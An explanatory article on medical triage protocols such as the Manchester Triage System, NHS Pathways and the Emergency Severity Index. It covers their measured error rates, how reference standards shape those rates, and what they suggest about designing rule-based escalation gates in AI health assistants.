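# Medical triage protocols and what they show about rule-based AI gating

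## Triage protocols and AI gates: the basic ideas

Triage sorts patients by how soon they need care, before anyone has made a diagnosis. Emergency departments, ambulance services and telephone advice lines all do it. Since the late 1970s, more and more of them have used written protocols, whose fixed questions and conditions turn what a patient reports into a level of urgency. Staff can often overrule these protocols. Builders of AI systems similarly need a way to decide which cases a chatbot or automated assistant may handle and which must go to a person or an ambulance. Triage offers decades of measurements of how fixed escalation rules perform alongside human judgment.

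### What triage is for

Triage is needed when more patients want care than staff can see at once. Mackway-Jones, Marsden and Windle (2006), in *Emergency Triage*, the manual of the Manchester Triage System, describe it as a way of managing clinical risk under those conditions. Triage sets the order of care without diagnosing the patient. They write that the encounter is so short that attempts at an accurate diagnosis "are doomed to fail". A diagnosis would also not be enough to set priority. If two people have sprained ankles, and one is in severe pain while the other has none, the one in pain should have higher priority.

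Who does the sorting depends on where the patient turns for help. At a hospital entrance, it is usually a nurse. In an ambulance control room, a dispatcher decides what kind of crew to send. On a telephone advice line, a nurse or call handler decides which service the caller should use and how soon, or may advise staying at home. Staff on the telephone cannot see the patient or take a pulse. Sexton, Dale and colleagues (2022), in *Service use, clinical outcomes and user experience associated with urgent care services*, note that England and Scotland staff their advice lines with call handlers who have no clinical training, while most other countries rely mainly on nurses.

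### From unaided judgment to written rules

Early triage in emergency departments relied on intuition. Mackway-Jones and colleagues recall that the only common tool in the 1980s, an interview format known as SOAPE, structured the conversation but gave no guidance about its outcome. Each decision could therefore be unique to the nurse who made it, and nobody could reproduce or audit it. Departments also used different scales. Some used colours, others letters or numbers, and the second-highest level meant a wait of under 15 minutes in one scheme and under 10 in another.

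Ambulance dispatch had moved to written rules earlier. Jeff Clawson, a physician advising the Salt Lake City Fire Department, wrote 29 protocols in 1978, and dispatchers there began using them in September 1979, according to *Baby Steps* (Fraizer, 2013), published in the journal of the protocols' own standards body. This was the start of the Medical Priority Dispatch System. *Significant Success* (Clawson, 2016) calls early compliance "haphazard". Los Angeles turned to the same protocols in 1988, after city auditors criticised its dispatching. Paramedics had gone to most of the previous year's 200,372 medical incidents, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Fire Dept. Begins Overhaul of Medical Emergency System*, and some were busy with first aid when life-threatening calls such as heart attacks came in. The auditors also found that call-takers had "seriously mishandled" some calls.

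The Manchester Triage Group, made up of senior emergency physicians and nurses, formed in November 1994 and published its system in 1996. The system has a flowchart for each presenting complaint. The signs and symptoms in the flowchart, called discriminators, determine which of five urgency levels the patient is assigned. In 2005 its editors wrote that hospitals were using the system, in many languages, for tens of millions of patients a year.

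The first step in telephone advice in England was NHS Direct, a nurse-run line whose pilots opened on 23 March 1998, according to Hansard (1998), the record of Parliament. The nurses used decision software, which at first was one of three products depending on the site. O'Cathain, Sampson and colleagues interviewed 24 of the nurses for *Nurses' views of using computerized decision support software in NHS Direct* (2004). The nurses valued the software as a safety net and a source of consistency between colleagues with different backgrounds. They relied on it most when a call fell outside their own experience, and only one felt confident working without it.

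Other routes into urgent care kept using their own methods. Digital Health's *On the right pathway* describes some services that used local protocols, some that used software imported from abroad, and some that passed callers straight to a doctor or nurse. The health service responded with NHS Pathways, a single set of computer-guided questions. By February 2009 it had handled more than a million calls in the North East of England, and Digital Health's *NHS Pathways go national* (2009) reported that the Department of Health had approved it for ambulance services generally. The NHS 111 telephone line then adopted it. The Conversation's *Potential issues with NHS111 were lost in rush to roll it out* reports that four pilot sites went live in autumn 2010 and the national launch followed in spring 2013. Medical Xpress (2013) reported that trained call handlers who were not clinicians staffed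 the line at that point, with nurse advisers supporting them. According to the RCGP's *NHS pathways national clinical governance group*, NHS Pathways now supports more than 15 million calls a year.

The Dutch equivalent is the Netherlands Triage Standard (NTS). Erkelens, Rutten and colleagues (2020), in *Accuracy of telephone triage in patients suspected of transient ischaemic attack*, explain that an expert panel derived it from existing Dutch telephone guidelines and the Manchester system. Out-of-hours general practice has used it since 2011, although Skipr's *NTS ontwikkelt triage voor zorg ouderen en gehandicapten* says it has been the norm in Dutch acute care since 2005. Rijpkema, Verheij and Ramerman (2021), in *Veranderingen in de urgentietoekenning door de triagist na wijzigingen in de triagecriteria*, describe the NTS as an attempt to standardise how staff assign urgency, although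 staff may still raise or lower the level afterwards.

### Counting the errors

Suppose 1,000 people call an advice line, and assume for now that we know which of them need urgent care. The numbers are invented.

| | Truly urgent | Not urgent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Protocol gives "urgent"** | 90 | 180 | 270 |
| **Protocol gives "not urgent"** | 10 | 720 | 730 |
| **Total** | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

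The 10 urgent callers rated low are cases of undertriage, and the 180 non-urgent callers rated high are cases of overtriage. Sensitivity is the share of truly urgent cases that the protocol rates urgent, here 90 of 100, or 90%. Specificity is the share of non-urgent cases that it rates non-urgent, here 720 of 900, or 80%. Positive predictive value is the share of "urgent" ratings that are right, here 90 of 270, or only a third.

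The positive predictive value is low because non-urgent callers outnumber urgent ones nine to one, so a modest error rate among the non-urgent callers produces many false alarms. If only 10 callers in 1,000 were truly urgent, the same rules, with the same sensitivity and specificity, would catch 9 of them and raise 198 false alarms. The positive predictive value would then fall to about 4%.

Undertriage can hurt urgent patients by leaving them waiting, and overtriage can hurt them too, because it puts less urgent patients in the same queue. *Pediatric emergency triage systems* (2022) warns that a protocol with high sensitivity and low specificity can make urgent patients wait longer.

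Undertriage and overtriage rates are harder to compare than the raw counts because researchers divide by different totals. The 10 missed callers are 10% of the urgent callers but 1% of all callers. *Validity of the Manchester Triage System in emergency care* (Zachariasse, Seiger and colleagues, 2017) reports both rates as shares of all patients. *Calculating trauma triage precision* (Lossius, Rehn and colleagues, 2012) defines undertriage as one minus sensitivity and overtriage as one minus positive predictive value. The 180 overtriaged callers therefore give an overtriage rate of 18% by the first method and 67% by the second.

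Trauma services also use the Cribari matrix, which divides the number of missed patients by the number of all patients who did not get the top response (10 of 730 in the example, or 1.4%). The results of the different methods vary by similar margins in real reports. In the Swedish study *Trauma triage criteria as predictors of severe injury*, 47 missed patients amount to an undertriage rate of 11.2% by the matrix and 28.8% as a share of the severely injured. Critics object that the matrix understates undertriage wherever most injuries are minor, because the minor cases enlarge the denominator. *Determining the Optimal Cutoff Value for the Reverse Shock Index* (2025) repeats this objection.

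Most protocols also have five or six levels, while the table has only two. To calculate sensitivity, Zachariasse and colleagues counted the top two Manchester levels as high urgency and the other three as low. Giving a patient the fourth level when they needed the third counts as undertriage, but it therefore doesn't affect the sensitivity.

### Why nobody observes true urgency

In practice, nobody knows which patients are truly urgent, although the table requires that knowledge. Urgency depends on what would happen to a patient who had to wait, and nobody can find that out once staff have treated the patient promptly. Researchers therefore use a reference standard, which is later evidence that stands in for true urgency, such as a diagnosis, an admission or an expert panel's opinion.

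The Manchester group looked for a simple marker of correct triage. It spent considerable time on "sentinel diagnoses", conditions that an auditor could identify afterwards, but concluded that even a retrospective diagnosis could not accurately predict a patient's priority on arrival. Later researchers have used whatever their hospitals record. The review *Performance of triage systems in emergency care* (2019) counted 47 studies that used hospital admission, 27 that used length of stay in the emergency department, 13 that used admission to intensive care and 12 that used death in the department. Nine used expert opinion and eight used costs. Many studies used several of these measures.

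Zachariasse and colleagues had a panel of specialists build a composite standard. Its top category included adults who died in the department, entered intensive or high care, had emergency surgery within four hours, or had badly abnormal vital signs or a severely reduced level of consciousness. Of the rest, those admitted to an ordinary ward or given intravenous treatment in the department went into the middle category, and everyone else went into the lowest. The work is careful but has weaknesses. The researchers assumed vital signs were normal when nurses had not recorded them, and nurses had measured heart rate in 74% of patients in the top category but only 36% in the lowest. The researchers also wanted the standard to be independent of triage, which is hard to guarantee when it includes treatment. A high triage rating may itself make intravenous treatment or admission more likely, which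 would make the protocol appear correct.

The choice of standard can greatly change a protocol's measured accuracy. Zachariasse and colleagues found that the same triage ratings of adult patients at one Rotterdam hospital had a sensitivity of 0.80 when only intensive care admission or death counted as urgent, and 0.47 against the composite standard. Lossius and colleagues applied eight definitions of "major trauma" to the same 1,384 Norwegian patients, and undertriage ranged from 12.9% to 28.4%. The definition that gave the lowest undertriage also gave the highest overtriage, 89.4%.

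Erkelens and colleagues used final diagnoses, which look like a firmer measure, to judge the Dutch standard on callers with possible strokes. They still had to decide how quickly patients with each diagnosis needed help. They accepted a response within three hours for a minor stroke or a transient ischaemic attack (a brief loss of blood flow to the brain) and required a faster one for a major stroke, but other clinicians could reasonably set different limits. In *Development of outcomes for evaluating emergency care triage*, Johansson, Ekwall and colleagues (2023) asked 18 Swedish experts which outcomes should count, and the experts proposed 68.

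### Gates in AI systems

A gate is a step in an AI system that decides whether to proceed, refuse, or pass the case to a person or another service. For example, if a user tells a health chatbot halfway through a conversation about indigestion that the pain has spread to their left arm, the gate has to stop the conversation and tell the user to call an ambulance. Continuing to discuss antacids would be undertriage, and telling a user with heartburn to call an ambulance would be overtriage. If an assistant that answers a clinic's messages receives a request it has no authority to settle, such as a change of dose, the gate has to pass the request to a member of staff.

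NHS Pathways works like a gate that a person operates. NHS Digital's *How it works* describes a call handler who follows the questions on screen until they reach a recommended service, the call ends early, or a clinician takes over. If the caller has no single main symptom, the handler should seek clinical advice.

How much a gate's errors matter depends on whether a person checks its decisions. The Tony Blair Institute's *Preparing the NHS for the AI Era* describes an entirely digital route that would begin with an AI assistant and let some people diagnose, treat and discharge themselves without meeting a clinician. Dutch plans to supply triage content to patients' apps are more cautious. Skipr reports that a professional will always carry out the triage in the end.

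A gate can run on a deterministic rule, a written condition that always gives the same output for the same recorded input, such as "If the user reports chest pain and sweating, advise an ambulance." Anybody can read the rule, test it and predict what it will do, but it gives no guidance on cases its writers did not foresee. A learned model makes judgments based on its training data. It can respond to phrasing that no rule anticipates, but nobody can list in advance every mistake it will make.

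The word "recorded" matters in that definition because what goes into a fixed rule depends on how someone asks the questions and what someone types. One NHS Direct nurse told O'Cathain and colleagues about callers whose answers bring up a chest pain alert but who, when questioned further, mention having just eaten a banana and lain down.

### Where the comparison is weak

In triage, a human exercises judgment alongside the rule. Nurses told O'Cathain and colleagues that they listened to how callers spoke as well as what they said, and that they overruled the software when it could not take account of a patient's history. With experience, they also learned to choose their route through the questions so that the software would recommend what they had already decided. A learned model has different strengths and probably different blind spots. A single model may also repeat the same mistake in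 every conversation it handles, whereas a thousand nurses would vary. Evidence that nurses improve on a protocol is therefore not evidence that a model would.

Most patients also want the right help and do not usually try to defeat the protocol, although the NHS Direct nurses suspected some callers of exaggerating their symptoms and others of playing them down. Some users of AI systems do try to get past a gate, and they can keep rewording a request until it works. Error rates measured on mostly cooperative callers are therefore a poor guide to how well a rule would stop these users.

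## How a protocol turns a complaint into an urgency level

The Manchester Triage System is the easiest protocol to follow on paper. A nurse chooses a flowchart, then decides which sign on it the patient has, and that sign determines the urgency level.

### One patient through the Manchester system

The version that Zachariasse and colleagues studied has 52 flowcharts, with titles such as "Headache", "Shortness of breath" and "Wounds". The number varies with the edition, and Valença and Peres (2024) count 55 in *Urgent need for reform*. Each flowchart ranks its discriminators by urgency. The nurse opens the flowchart that best fits the complaint and works down it until reaching a discriminator that is present, which sets the urgency level and ends triage.

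Some discriminators, such as "persistent vomiting", appear on only a few flowcharts. Six general kinds recur throughout. *Manchester triage system in paediatric emergency care* lists them as life threat, pain, haemorrhage, acuteness of onset, level of consciousness and temperature. Each discriminator leads to the same urgency level on every flowchart that includes it.

Suppose a man walks in with a headache that began this morning. He is alert, has no fever and rates his pain six out of ten, which the nurse counts as moderate.

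| Level | Maximum wait | Examples of discriminators | This patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Immediate** | 0 minutes | Blocked airway, inadequate breathing, shock | None present |
| **Very urgent** | 10 minutes | Reduced consciousness, severe pain | None present |
| **Urgent** | 60 minutes | Moderate pain, high temperature | Moderate pain, so triage stops |
| **Standard** | 120 minutes | Recent mild pain | Not reached |
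| **Non-urgent** | 240 minutes | None of the above | Not reached |

He should see a doctor within an hour. If the nurse had counted his pain as severe, she would have stopped one level higher and the limit would have been ten minutes.

The method does not add signs together. If the man had a high temperature as well as moderate pain, he would have two signs at the urgent level, and he would still be urgent. Patients can also be given a low level without the nurse finding any signs. Mackway-Jones and colleagues write that patients reach the standard level largely by default. Failing to check for a sign therefore has the same effect as finding that the patient does not have it.

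The waiting times are less fixed than the levels. The manual leaves them to local decision, "influenced by politics as much as medicine". The German version allows 30 minutes for urgent patients and the British version allows 60, according to Kiblboeck, Steinrueck and colleagues (2020) in *Evaluation of the Manchester triage system for patients with acute coronary syndrome*.

Valença and Peres object that some hospitals leave people with migraine or cluster headache waiting for up to two hours. But the rule they cite classifies severe pain as very urgent. If a patient in agony waits that long and the department is not running late, a nurse has probably recorded the pain as less than severe, and rewriting the flowchart would not fix that.

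### Three designs for the telephone

Dutch nurses using the Netherlands Triage Standard (NTS) begin with a compulsory check for immediate danger, covering airway, breathing, circulation and "disability" (the state of the nervous system). If the caller's life is in immediate danger, an ambulance goes at once. Otherwise the nurse picks one of 56 complaints, based on the symptom she suspects is most severe (*Impact of COVID-19 pandemic on the accuracy of telephone triage*). After about five questions, the software computes an urgency level (Spek, Venekamp and colleagues, 2024, *Accuracy of urgency allocation in patients with shortness of breath*). The levels run from U0, for a patient who needs resuscitation, to U5, for one who needs only advice. U1 means an ambulance within 15 minutes, U2 help within an hour, U3 within three hours and U4 within a day. *Aspects of triage for infants* reports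 238 triage criteria behind the questions.

The non-clinical call handlers who use NHS Pathways have less to decide than the Dutch nurse, who has to form a suspicion before the software can begin. NHS Pathways is a series of linked algorithms that starts with questions about life-threatening conditions and moves on to less urgent symptoms. Each route ends in a "disposition", which specifies a level of care and a time frame. About half of England's ambulance services use the system, as does NHS 111.

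The Medical Priority Dispatch System assigns each call a code. The dispatcher first finds out where the patient is and whether they are awake and breathing, then opens a numbered protocol for the main complaint, such as Protocol 10 for chest pain. The answers to scripted questions determine a letter, from A (Alpha) for the least serious calls to D (Delta) and E (Echo) for the most serious, and a number for the particular finding. A separate letter, Omega, marks calls that may not need an ambulance. The code 10-D-1 therefore means a chest pain call with a finding at the Delta level. Each ambulance service decides which crew to send for each code and how fast, so two cities can respond differently to the same code.

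### A protocol built on the nurse's judgment

The Emergency Severity Index, the usual system in American emergency departments, has no flowcharts. *Reliability and validity of triage systems in paediatric emergency care* lists it with the Manchester system among those in common use worldwide. The nurse takes four decisions in order:

1. Does the patient need an immediate life-saving intervention? If so, the patient is level 1.
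2. Is the situation high-risk, or is the patient newly confused, or in severe pain or distress? If so, the patient is level 2.
3. How many kinds of resource, such as blood tests, scans or intravenous drugs, will the patient probably need? None means level 5 and one means level 4. Two or more point to level 3.
4. If the patient is heading for level 3, are the vital signs in a danger zone? If so, the nurse considers level 2.

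In the Index's third step, the nurse predicts what resources the patient will need. Two nurses can follow the Index correctly and reach different levels because only one of them expects the doctor to order a scan. Brutschin, Kogej and colleagues (2021) point out in *The presentational flow chart "unwell adult" of the Manchester Triage System* that the Manchester system leaves resources out. But a Manchester nurse still has to decide which flowchart to open and then whether pain is severe.

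### Choosing the flowchart

Kiblboeck and colleagues reviewed 282 patients at one hospital who turned out to have a heart attack or unstable angina. Nurses had put 195 of them on the "chest pain" flowchart, 32 on "shortness of breath", 24 on "unwell adult", and eight each on "palpitations" and "collapsed adult". They put one patient with a major heart attack on the "vomiting" flowchart, which led to the standard urgency level. That patient later went into shock because the heart could not pump enough blood, but survived. The "vomiting" flowchart may well have matched what the nurse saw at the desk.

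"Unwell adult" is the flowchart for people whose complaint fits nothing more specific. At the University Hospital Bonn it was the third most used, with 1,143 of the 14,636 visits that Brutschin and colleagues examined. Of the patients on it, 3.6% died in hospital, against 1.5% of those on other flowcharts. Among the patients who died, nurses had given one of the top two urgency levels to 34% of the "unwell adult" group and 76% of the others. Part of the reason is that people with vague symptoms are hard for anyone to assess, but the flowchart also gives nurses fewer specific signs to look for.

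Dutch data on telephone triage show a similar pattern. Erkelens and colleagues studied 1,269 callers with symptoms that suggested a stroke or a transient ischaemic attack. The share for whom the software computed U1 or U2 differed greatly with the complaint the nurse had picked.

| Complaint chosen | Callers | Computed as U1 or U2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Neurological deficit** | 807 | 73% |
| **Headache** | 51 | 45% |
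| **Leg or arm problem** | 45 | 24% |
| **Dizziness** | 108 | 19% |
| **Vision problem** | 27 | 7% |

Part of the difference comes from the callers' actual conditions, since inner-ear balance disorders, which are rarely dangerous, were more common among those with low ratings. But "neurological deficit" is a clinician's phrase, and a nurse who picks it probably already suspects a stroke. The software's rating then partly reflects a judgment the nurse made before the software calculated it.

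However, a nurse who picks the wrong flowchart often still reaches the right urgency level. In *Reliability analysis of the Manchester Triage System* (2018), Souza, Chianca and colleagues gave 28 written cases to 361 Brazilian nurses. On average, the nurses chose the right flowchart in 20.6 cases, the right discriminator in 16.4 and the right level in 21.7. They could reach the right level with the wrong discriminator because many discriminators share a level. Discriminator choice accounted for 77% of the variation in how many levels a nurse got right, while flowchart choice accounted for only 16%.

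The researchers emailed 6,227 nurses, and those who chose to take part may have been keener than most. The cases also listed the relevant signs, so the nurses didn't have to ask patients anything.

### Asking the questions

*Quality of clinical aspects of call handling* (Derkx, Rethans and colleagues, 2008) tested how much staff at Dutch out-of-hours centres asked callers before the centres had the NTS software. Over a year, trained callers posing as patients or parents made 357 calls to 17 centres, presenting seven different cases, and staff at the centres never noticed. For each case, panels of general practitioners had agreed which questions were obligatory and whether the patient needed to come in that evening or could manage at home.

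Six of the cases formed pairs that differed by only one fact, which the caller would reveal only if asked. In one pair, a parent says that a five-year-old boy has just vomited and asks whether to give him paracetamol. In the second version, the boy also fell that afternoon and has a swelling on the back of his head.

Staff asked 21% of the required questions. They reached the appropriate outcome in 58% of calls, underestimated the urgency in 41% and overestimated it in 1%. The 58% overstates how well they judged urgency, because four of the seven cases needed only self-care advice, and giving that advice on every call would have been right 57% of the time. In the three cases that needed a visit the same evening, staff told the caller to come in on only 17 of 153 calls. For the boy with the head injury, they reached the right outcome in about one call in 50.

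Asking more questions did not ensure the right outcome. Staff at one centre asked 42% of the obligatory questions, twice the average, and reached the right outcome in 52% of calls. Another call-taker learned that an adult with a nosebleed also had unexplained bruises, which can point to a dangerous bleeding disorder, but told the caller to see a doctor the following week because "there might be something wrong with your blood".

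Derkx and colleagues designed their cases so that failing to ask a question would matter. They left out cases that needed immediate care, which earlier research had found staff judged more accurately. The results are therefore worse than they would be for an ordinary evening's calls. The team suggested software that would at least show staff the obligatory questions.

The NTS now does that, but important facts still don't come up in many calls. When Erkelens and colleagues listened to recordings of 1,269 calls from 2014 to 2016, they could establish whether the patient's face was drooping in only 713, whether the patient had arm weakness in 772, and whether the patient had trouble communicating in 769. These are the main signs that public stroke campaigns teach people to look for. Spek and colleagues listened to recordings of 1,833 calls about shortness of breath. Chest pain came up in 839,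 and a swollen calf, which can be a sign of a blood clot that may travel to the lungs, came up in 41.

Some signs go unmentioned for good reason, since a nurse who is already sending an ambulance has reason to stop asking questions. In the stroke study, calls that the NTS rated as high urgency were about a minute and a half shorter than the rest. For the other callers, a sign that nobody mentions cannot affect the computed level.

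### Recording the answers

An answer also has to fit the software. In *The impact of using computer decision-support software in primary care*, Murdoch, Barnes and colleagues analysed 22 calls to nurses who used a program called Odyssey at one English general practice. Ten of the calls had video of the nurse's screen.

One woman told the nurse that she had felt dizzy and sick most mornings. She then described back pain so bad that she could not get out of bed, and wondered if she had a water infection. By the time she mentioned her back, the nurse was typing "nausea", and the next questions were about nausea.

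The nurse entered the same woman's dizziness into the program twice. Under nausea, she recorded it as "possible/mild". Later, under back pain, she clicked yes on a yes-or-no item about dizziness on standing, and a message appeared telling her to call an emergency ambulance. Both entries were reasonable readings of what the woman had said, but they pointed to very different levels of urgency. The nurse closed the program and booked an appointment with a doctor for that morning.

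Other answers fitted none of the options. One patient, asked how often she was sick, said it happened every time she ate but that she had hardly eaten since Sunday. The nurse moved the mouse up and down the list before choosing "unsure". Another patient, asked to score her pain from nought to ten, said only that it was slightly better after paracetamol. Spelling mattered too. One nurse typed "ezema", got no match, and tried two other words before the eczema questions opened.

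Murdoch and colleagues picked these calls because something went wrong in them, so the calls don't show how often that happens. The four nurses had also used Odyssey for only about eight weeks. They might fumble less with more experience, although the NHS Direct nurses also learned through experience to steer their software.

Odyssey also treats a missing answer differently from the Manchester system. Its most serious questions start at the highest urgency, and if the nurse skips one, the program recommends an emergency response. On a Manchester flowchart, skipping a question moves the patient towards the standard level. When staff are hurried, Odyssey therefore produces false alarms, while the Manchester system misses emergencies.

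### When software puts the questions to the patient

Software can ask the questions instead of a person, and it is more dependable in one respect. As Ilicki, Edman and colleagues (2025) write in *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events*, "it will never forget to ask a question". They tested a symptom checker that most Swedish regions offer to patients online. It runs on deterministic rules, and its medical content comes from the national guidelines that Swedish telephone nurses follow. Some of the team worked for Platform24, which sells digital triage software.

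Swedish health providers must report adverse events to a national inspectorate, and the researchers turned 69 reports of failed telephone triage into short written test cases. Seven doctors each played the patient and entered every case into the checker, which made 483 trials, of which the researchers kept 390. The checker gave the urgency level that the guidelines required in 91% of the kept trials, and that level or a higher one in 94%.

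Those figures mainly measure how faithfully the checker reproduces the guidelines, since its rules come from the same source. The researchers also excluded cases with extremely unusual symptoms, reasoning that no triage under the guidelines could have caught them.

All 34 wrong ratings came from six cases. In two of these, the checker never asked certain follow-up questions because its medical content either lacked them or didn't link them to the answers that should have triggered them. As a result, 11 of the 14 attempts at those two cases produced an urgency rating that was too low. Under the guidelines these patients needed immediate assessment, but one attempt ended in advice to wait. Nearly every doctor who entered those cases was affected by the same gaps, whereas in a group of nurses a few would probably have thought to ask the missing questions.

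Two more cases involved children who were unusually thirsty or passing a lot of urine, which can be an early sign of diabetes. The designers had deliberately allowed a day for assessment instead of a few hours if the user answered no to a list of other symptoms. All 14 attempts therefore counted as undertriage, although the designers might call it a disagreement with the guidelines. The last two cases were rated too urgent.

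The discarded trials are at least as informative. The researchers dropped 35 because five of the cases were too vague to have a single right answer. One described a young woman with a cough and a heavy feeling in her chest, and the level depended on whether the doctor playing her claimed to be breathless at rest or only when walking. They dropped another 58, or 13% of the attempts at the 64 remaining cases, because the doctor had left out a symptom listed in the written case or added one. In one of these trials, the case described a woman with a painful, swollen arm after gallbladder surgery. The doctor added sudden weakness in the arm, and the level rose from assessment within a few hours to immediate assessment.

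In every discarded trial, the checker's level was appropriate for the symptoms the doctor had entered. The doctors worked from a written description, with no pain or fear to distract them. Real patients may do worse because they do not know the medical terms, or better because they can feel what they are describing.

### What fills in the conditions of an AI gate

The rule in an AI gate is likewise only as reliable as whatever decides whether its conditions are met. Suppose the gate uses the earlier rule, which advises an ambulance for chest pain and sweating, and a user types "my chest feels tight and my shirt is soaked". A form, a keyword search or a language model has to decide whether that message meets both conditions, which is much harder than applying the rule afterwards.

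The effect of errors at this step depends on how the rule combines signs. Suppose the system recognises each sign in nine out of ten users who have it, and that its misses are independent. A rule that requires two signs will then fire for 81% of the users who have both, and a rule that requires three will fire for 73% of the users who have all three. A rule that fires on either of two signs will catch 99% of the users who have both, but it will also raise more false alarms. Manchester flowcharts work like this last rule, since any one discriminator is enough to set a level.

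Designers also have to decide how the system handles an unanswered question. If a user ignores the question about sweating, the system can treat the answer as no, as a Manchester flowchart in effect does, or assume the worst, as Odyssey does with its most serious questions. It can also ask again or pass the conversation to a person. If designers don't decide, the system will usually treat the answer as no, because a rule doesn't fire until someone marks its condition as true.

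Tests that start from completed fields will miss all of these errors. The 58 Swedish trials with mismatched symptoms would have passed such a test. A more useful test starts from what users type and records how the system filled in each condition. Developers can then see whether a wrong outcome came from the rule or from its inputs, which matters because rewriting the rule will fix only errors in the rule.

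## How often emergency department protocols get urgency wrong

In several large studies of emergency department triage, nurses using a written protocol assigned an urgency level that matched the reference standard for between a third and two-thirds of patients. Most of their errors were overtriage, or rating patients as more urgent than they were, but they also often missed a third or more of the patients who most needed fast care. These figures measure the combined performance of nurse and protocol.

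### One protocol in three hospitals

Zachariasse and colleagues followed all 306,090 patients who came to three emergency departments over a year, and had enough information to judge 288,663 of them. Erasmus MC, a university hospital that specialises in complex cases, and Maasstad, a general teaching hospital, are both in Rotterdam. The third hospital, Fernando Fonseca in Lisbon, sees about 250,000 patients a year, many with minor complaints, because people there often cannot get to a family doctor. Trained nurses at all three used a computerised Manchester system.

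The researchers compared each rating with their composite standard, which sorts patients into three categories by their vital signs and the care they later received. Patients in the top category should have been rated at one of the two highest Manchester levels, those in the middle category "urgent", and everyone else "standard" or "non-urgent". The results for adults were as follows.

| | Erasmus MC | Maasstad | Fernando Fonseca |
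|---|---|---|---|
| **Adults** | 19,398 | 25,500 | 177,705 |
| **Correct** | 61.6% | 49.7% | 51.7% |
| **Overtriaged** | 26.9% | 44.0% | 34.3% |
| **Undertriaged** | 11.5% | 6.2% | 14.1% |
| **Sensitivity** | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.87 |
| **Specificity** | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| **Sensitivity for intensive care or death** | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.84 |

Lisbon had the best sensitivity and also the most undertriage, which is possible because sensitivity depends only on patients in the top category. The confidence interval around Lisbon's sensitivity implies that its top category held no more than about 1,100 adults, and that nurses missed at most about 150 of them. So nearly all of the 24,981 undertriaged adults in Lisbon came from the middle category.

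Part of the gap between sensitivities of 0.47 and 0.87 comes from differences in what the hospitals recorded. Lisbon did not record emergency surgery or admission to high-care wards, so some patients who would have counted as missed emergencies in Rotterdam did not count in Lisbon. When the researchers used only intensive care admission or death, which all three hospitals recorded in a similar way, the sensitivities were nearly the same and their confidence intervals overlapped. Specificity still differed, at 0.91 for Erasmus MC and 0.84 to 0.85 for the others.

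The rest of the gap is harder to explain. Intensive care admissions were about eight times as common at Erasmus MC as in Lisbon, yet nurses at Erasmus MC put only 11% of patients in the top two levels, compared with 17% in Lisbon. Zachariasse and colleagues think patients with rare or multiple illnesses are harder to triage. They doubt the nurses applied the system differently, because all had formal training and earlier studies had found reasonable agreement between nurses. But the figures would look much the same if nurses at Erasmus MC had a higher threshold for calling someone very urgent.

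### How the denominator changes the message

The Dutch study *Manchester triage system in paediatric emergency care* covers 13,554 children under 16 at two hospitals in 2006 and 2007. It excludes another 10% of triaged children, whose urgency level nurses overruled. The reference standard had five urgency categories. Children with abnormal vital signs went in the most urgent category, and those with a potentially life-threatening diagnosis at the end of the visit went in the second. The remaining children were assigned to categories based on their tests, treatment and follow-up.

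The Manchester level matched the standard for 34% of the children, was too high for 54% and was too low for 12%. The researchers concluded that the system "errs on the safe side", but the same data can also support a much less reassuring conclusion. In this table, "urgent" means the top two categories, and the approximate counts are calculated from the published percentages.

| Measure | Children | Share |
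|---|---|---|
| **Rated too low, out of all children** | 1,661 of 13,554 | 12% |
| **Urgent but missed, out of all children** | about 260 of 13,554 | 2% |
| **Urgent but missed, out of urgent children** | about 260 of 705 | 37% |
| **Correctly rated "very urgent", out of all given that level** | 119 of 2,897 | 4% |

Only 5% of the children were urgent, so even a protocol that misses a large share of emergencies does so in a small percentage of all children. If an AI gate made the same errors, its developer could truthfully report either that it missed an emergency in 2% of conversations or that it missed 37% of emergencies.

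The 12% and the 37% also measure different errors, since most of the 1,661 undertriaged children were not missed emergencies.

The 4% is a harsh measure because it counts only exact matches. Of the 2,897 children rated "very urgent", 233 were sick enough for the top category. Counting them as rightly prioritised raises the share to 12%. By the reference standard, seven out of eight children with this rating still did not need to see a doctor within ten minutes.

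### The Emergency Severity Index in California

A much larger study examined the Emergency Severity Index using 5.3 million adult visits to 21 emergency departments run by the health provider Kaiser Permanente in northern California between 2016 and 2020. In *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*, Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023) wrote definitions of undertriage and overtriage that a computer could apply to each patient's record. For example, a patient at level 3 counted as undertriaged if they needed a critical drug or a ventilator, and as overtriaged if they used fewer than two kinds of resource.

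Nurses undertriaged 3.3% of all patients and overtriaged 28.9%. But among patients who needed a critical intervention, nurses had put 34% in the bottom three levels. The study's examples include a stroke patient who needed clot-dissolving treatment but had been given level 4.

The researchers considered about a third of the undertriage clinically meaningful, or roughly 1% of all visits. Among level 3 patients who turned out to need a drug from the second tier of critical medicines, nearly half needed concentrated dextrose, the treatment for dangerously low blood sugar. More than half of those patients were taking insulin or a sulfonylurea, both diabetes drugs that lower blood sugar. Their pharmacy records listed these drugs, so the computer could have shown them to the nurse.

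Among the 21 departments, the highest undertriage rate was three times the lowest, and the highest overtriage rate was two and a half times the lowest. The departments had the same owner, used the same protocol and were assessed with the same computerised definition of error, so patchy records cannot explain all the differences between hospitals in the Manchester study.

Undertriage delayed some care. Sax, Warton and colleagues (2025), in *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions*, studied 5,929 patients from the same hospitals with one of three dangerous diagnoses. When patients with bleeding around the brain were undertriaged, doctors ordered head scans 2.4 minutes later and blood pressure drugs 33 minutes later. For undertriaged patients with a tear in the aorta, the chest scan came 9 minutes later and the stay in the department was 64 minutes longer.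 The researchers did not measure whether these delays harmed anyone.

For major heart attacks, the difference was less than a minute. The triage level mattered much less because nurses at these hospitals arrange a heart tracing for anyone who might be having a heart attack. Doctors typically ordered the tracing within five minutes, whatever the triage level.

*Emergency Severity Index Version 4 and Triage of Pediatric Emergency Department Patients* (2024) shows that the Index was less accurate for children than for adults in the same hospital group. The figures are close to those for Dutch children under the Manchester system.

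| Study | Protocol | Patients or visits | Correct | Overtriaged | Undertriaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zachariasse and colleagues | Manchester | 222,603 adults | 50–62% | 27–44% | 6–14% |
| Zachariasse and colleagues | Manchester | 66,060 children | 46–60% | 37–50% | 4–6% |
| *Manchester triage system in paediatric emergency care* | Manchester | 13,554 children | 34% | 54% | 12% |
| Sax and colleagues | Emergency Severity Index | 5,315,176 adults | 68% | 29% | 3% |
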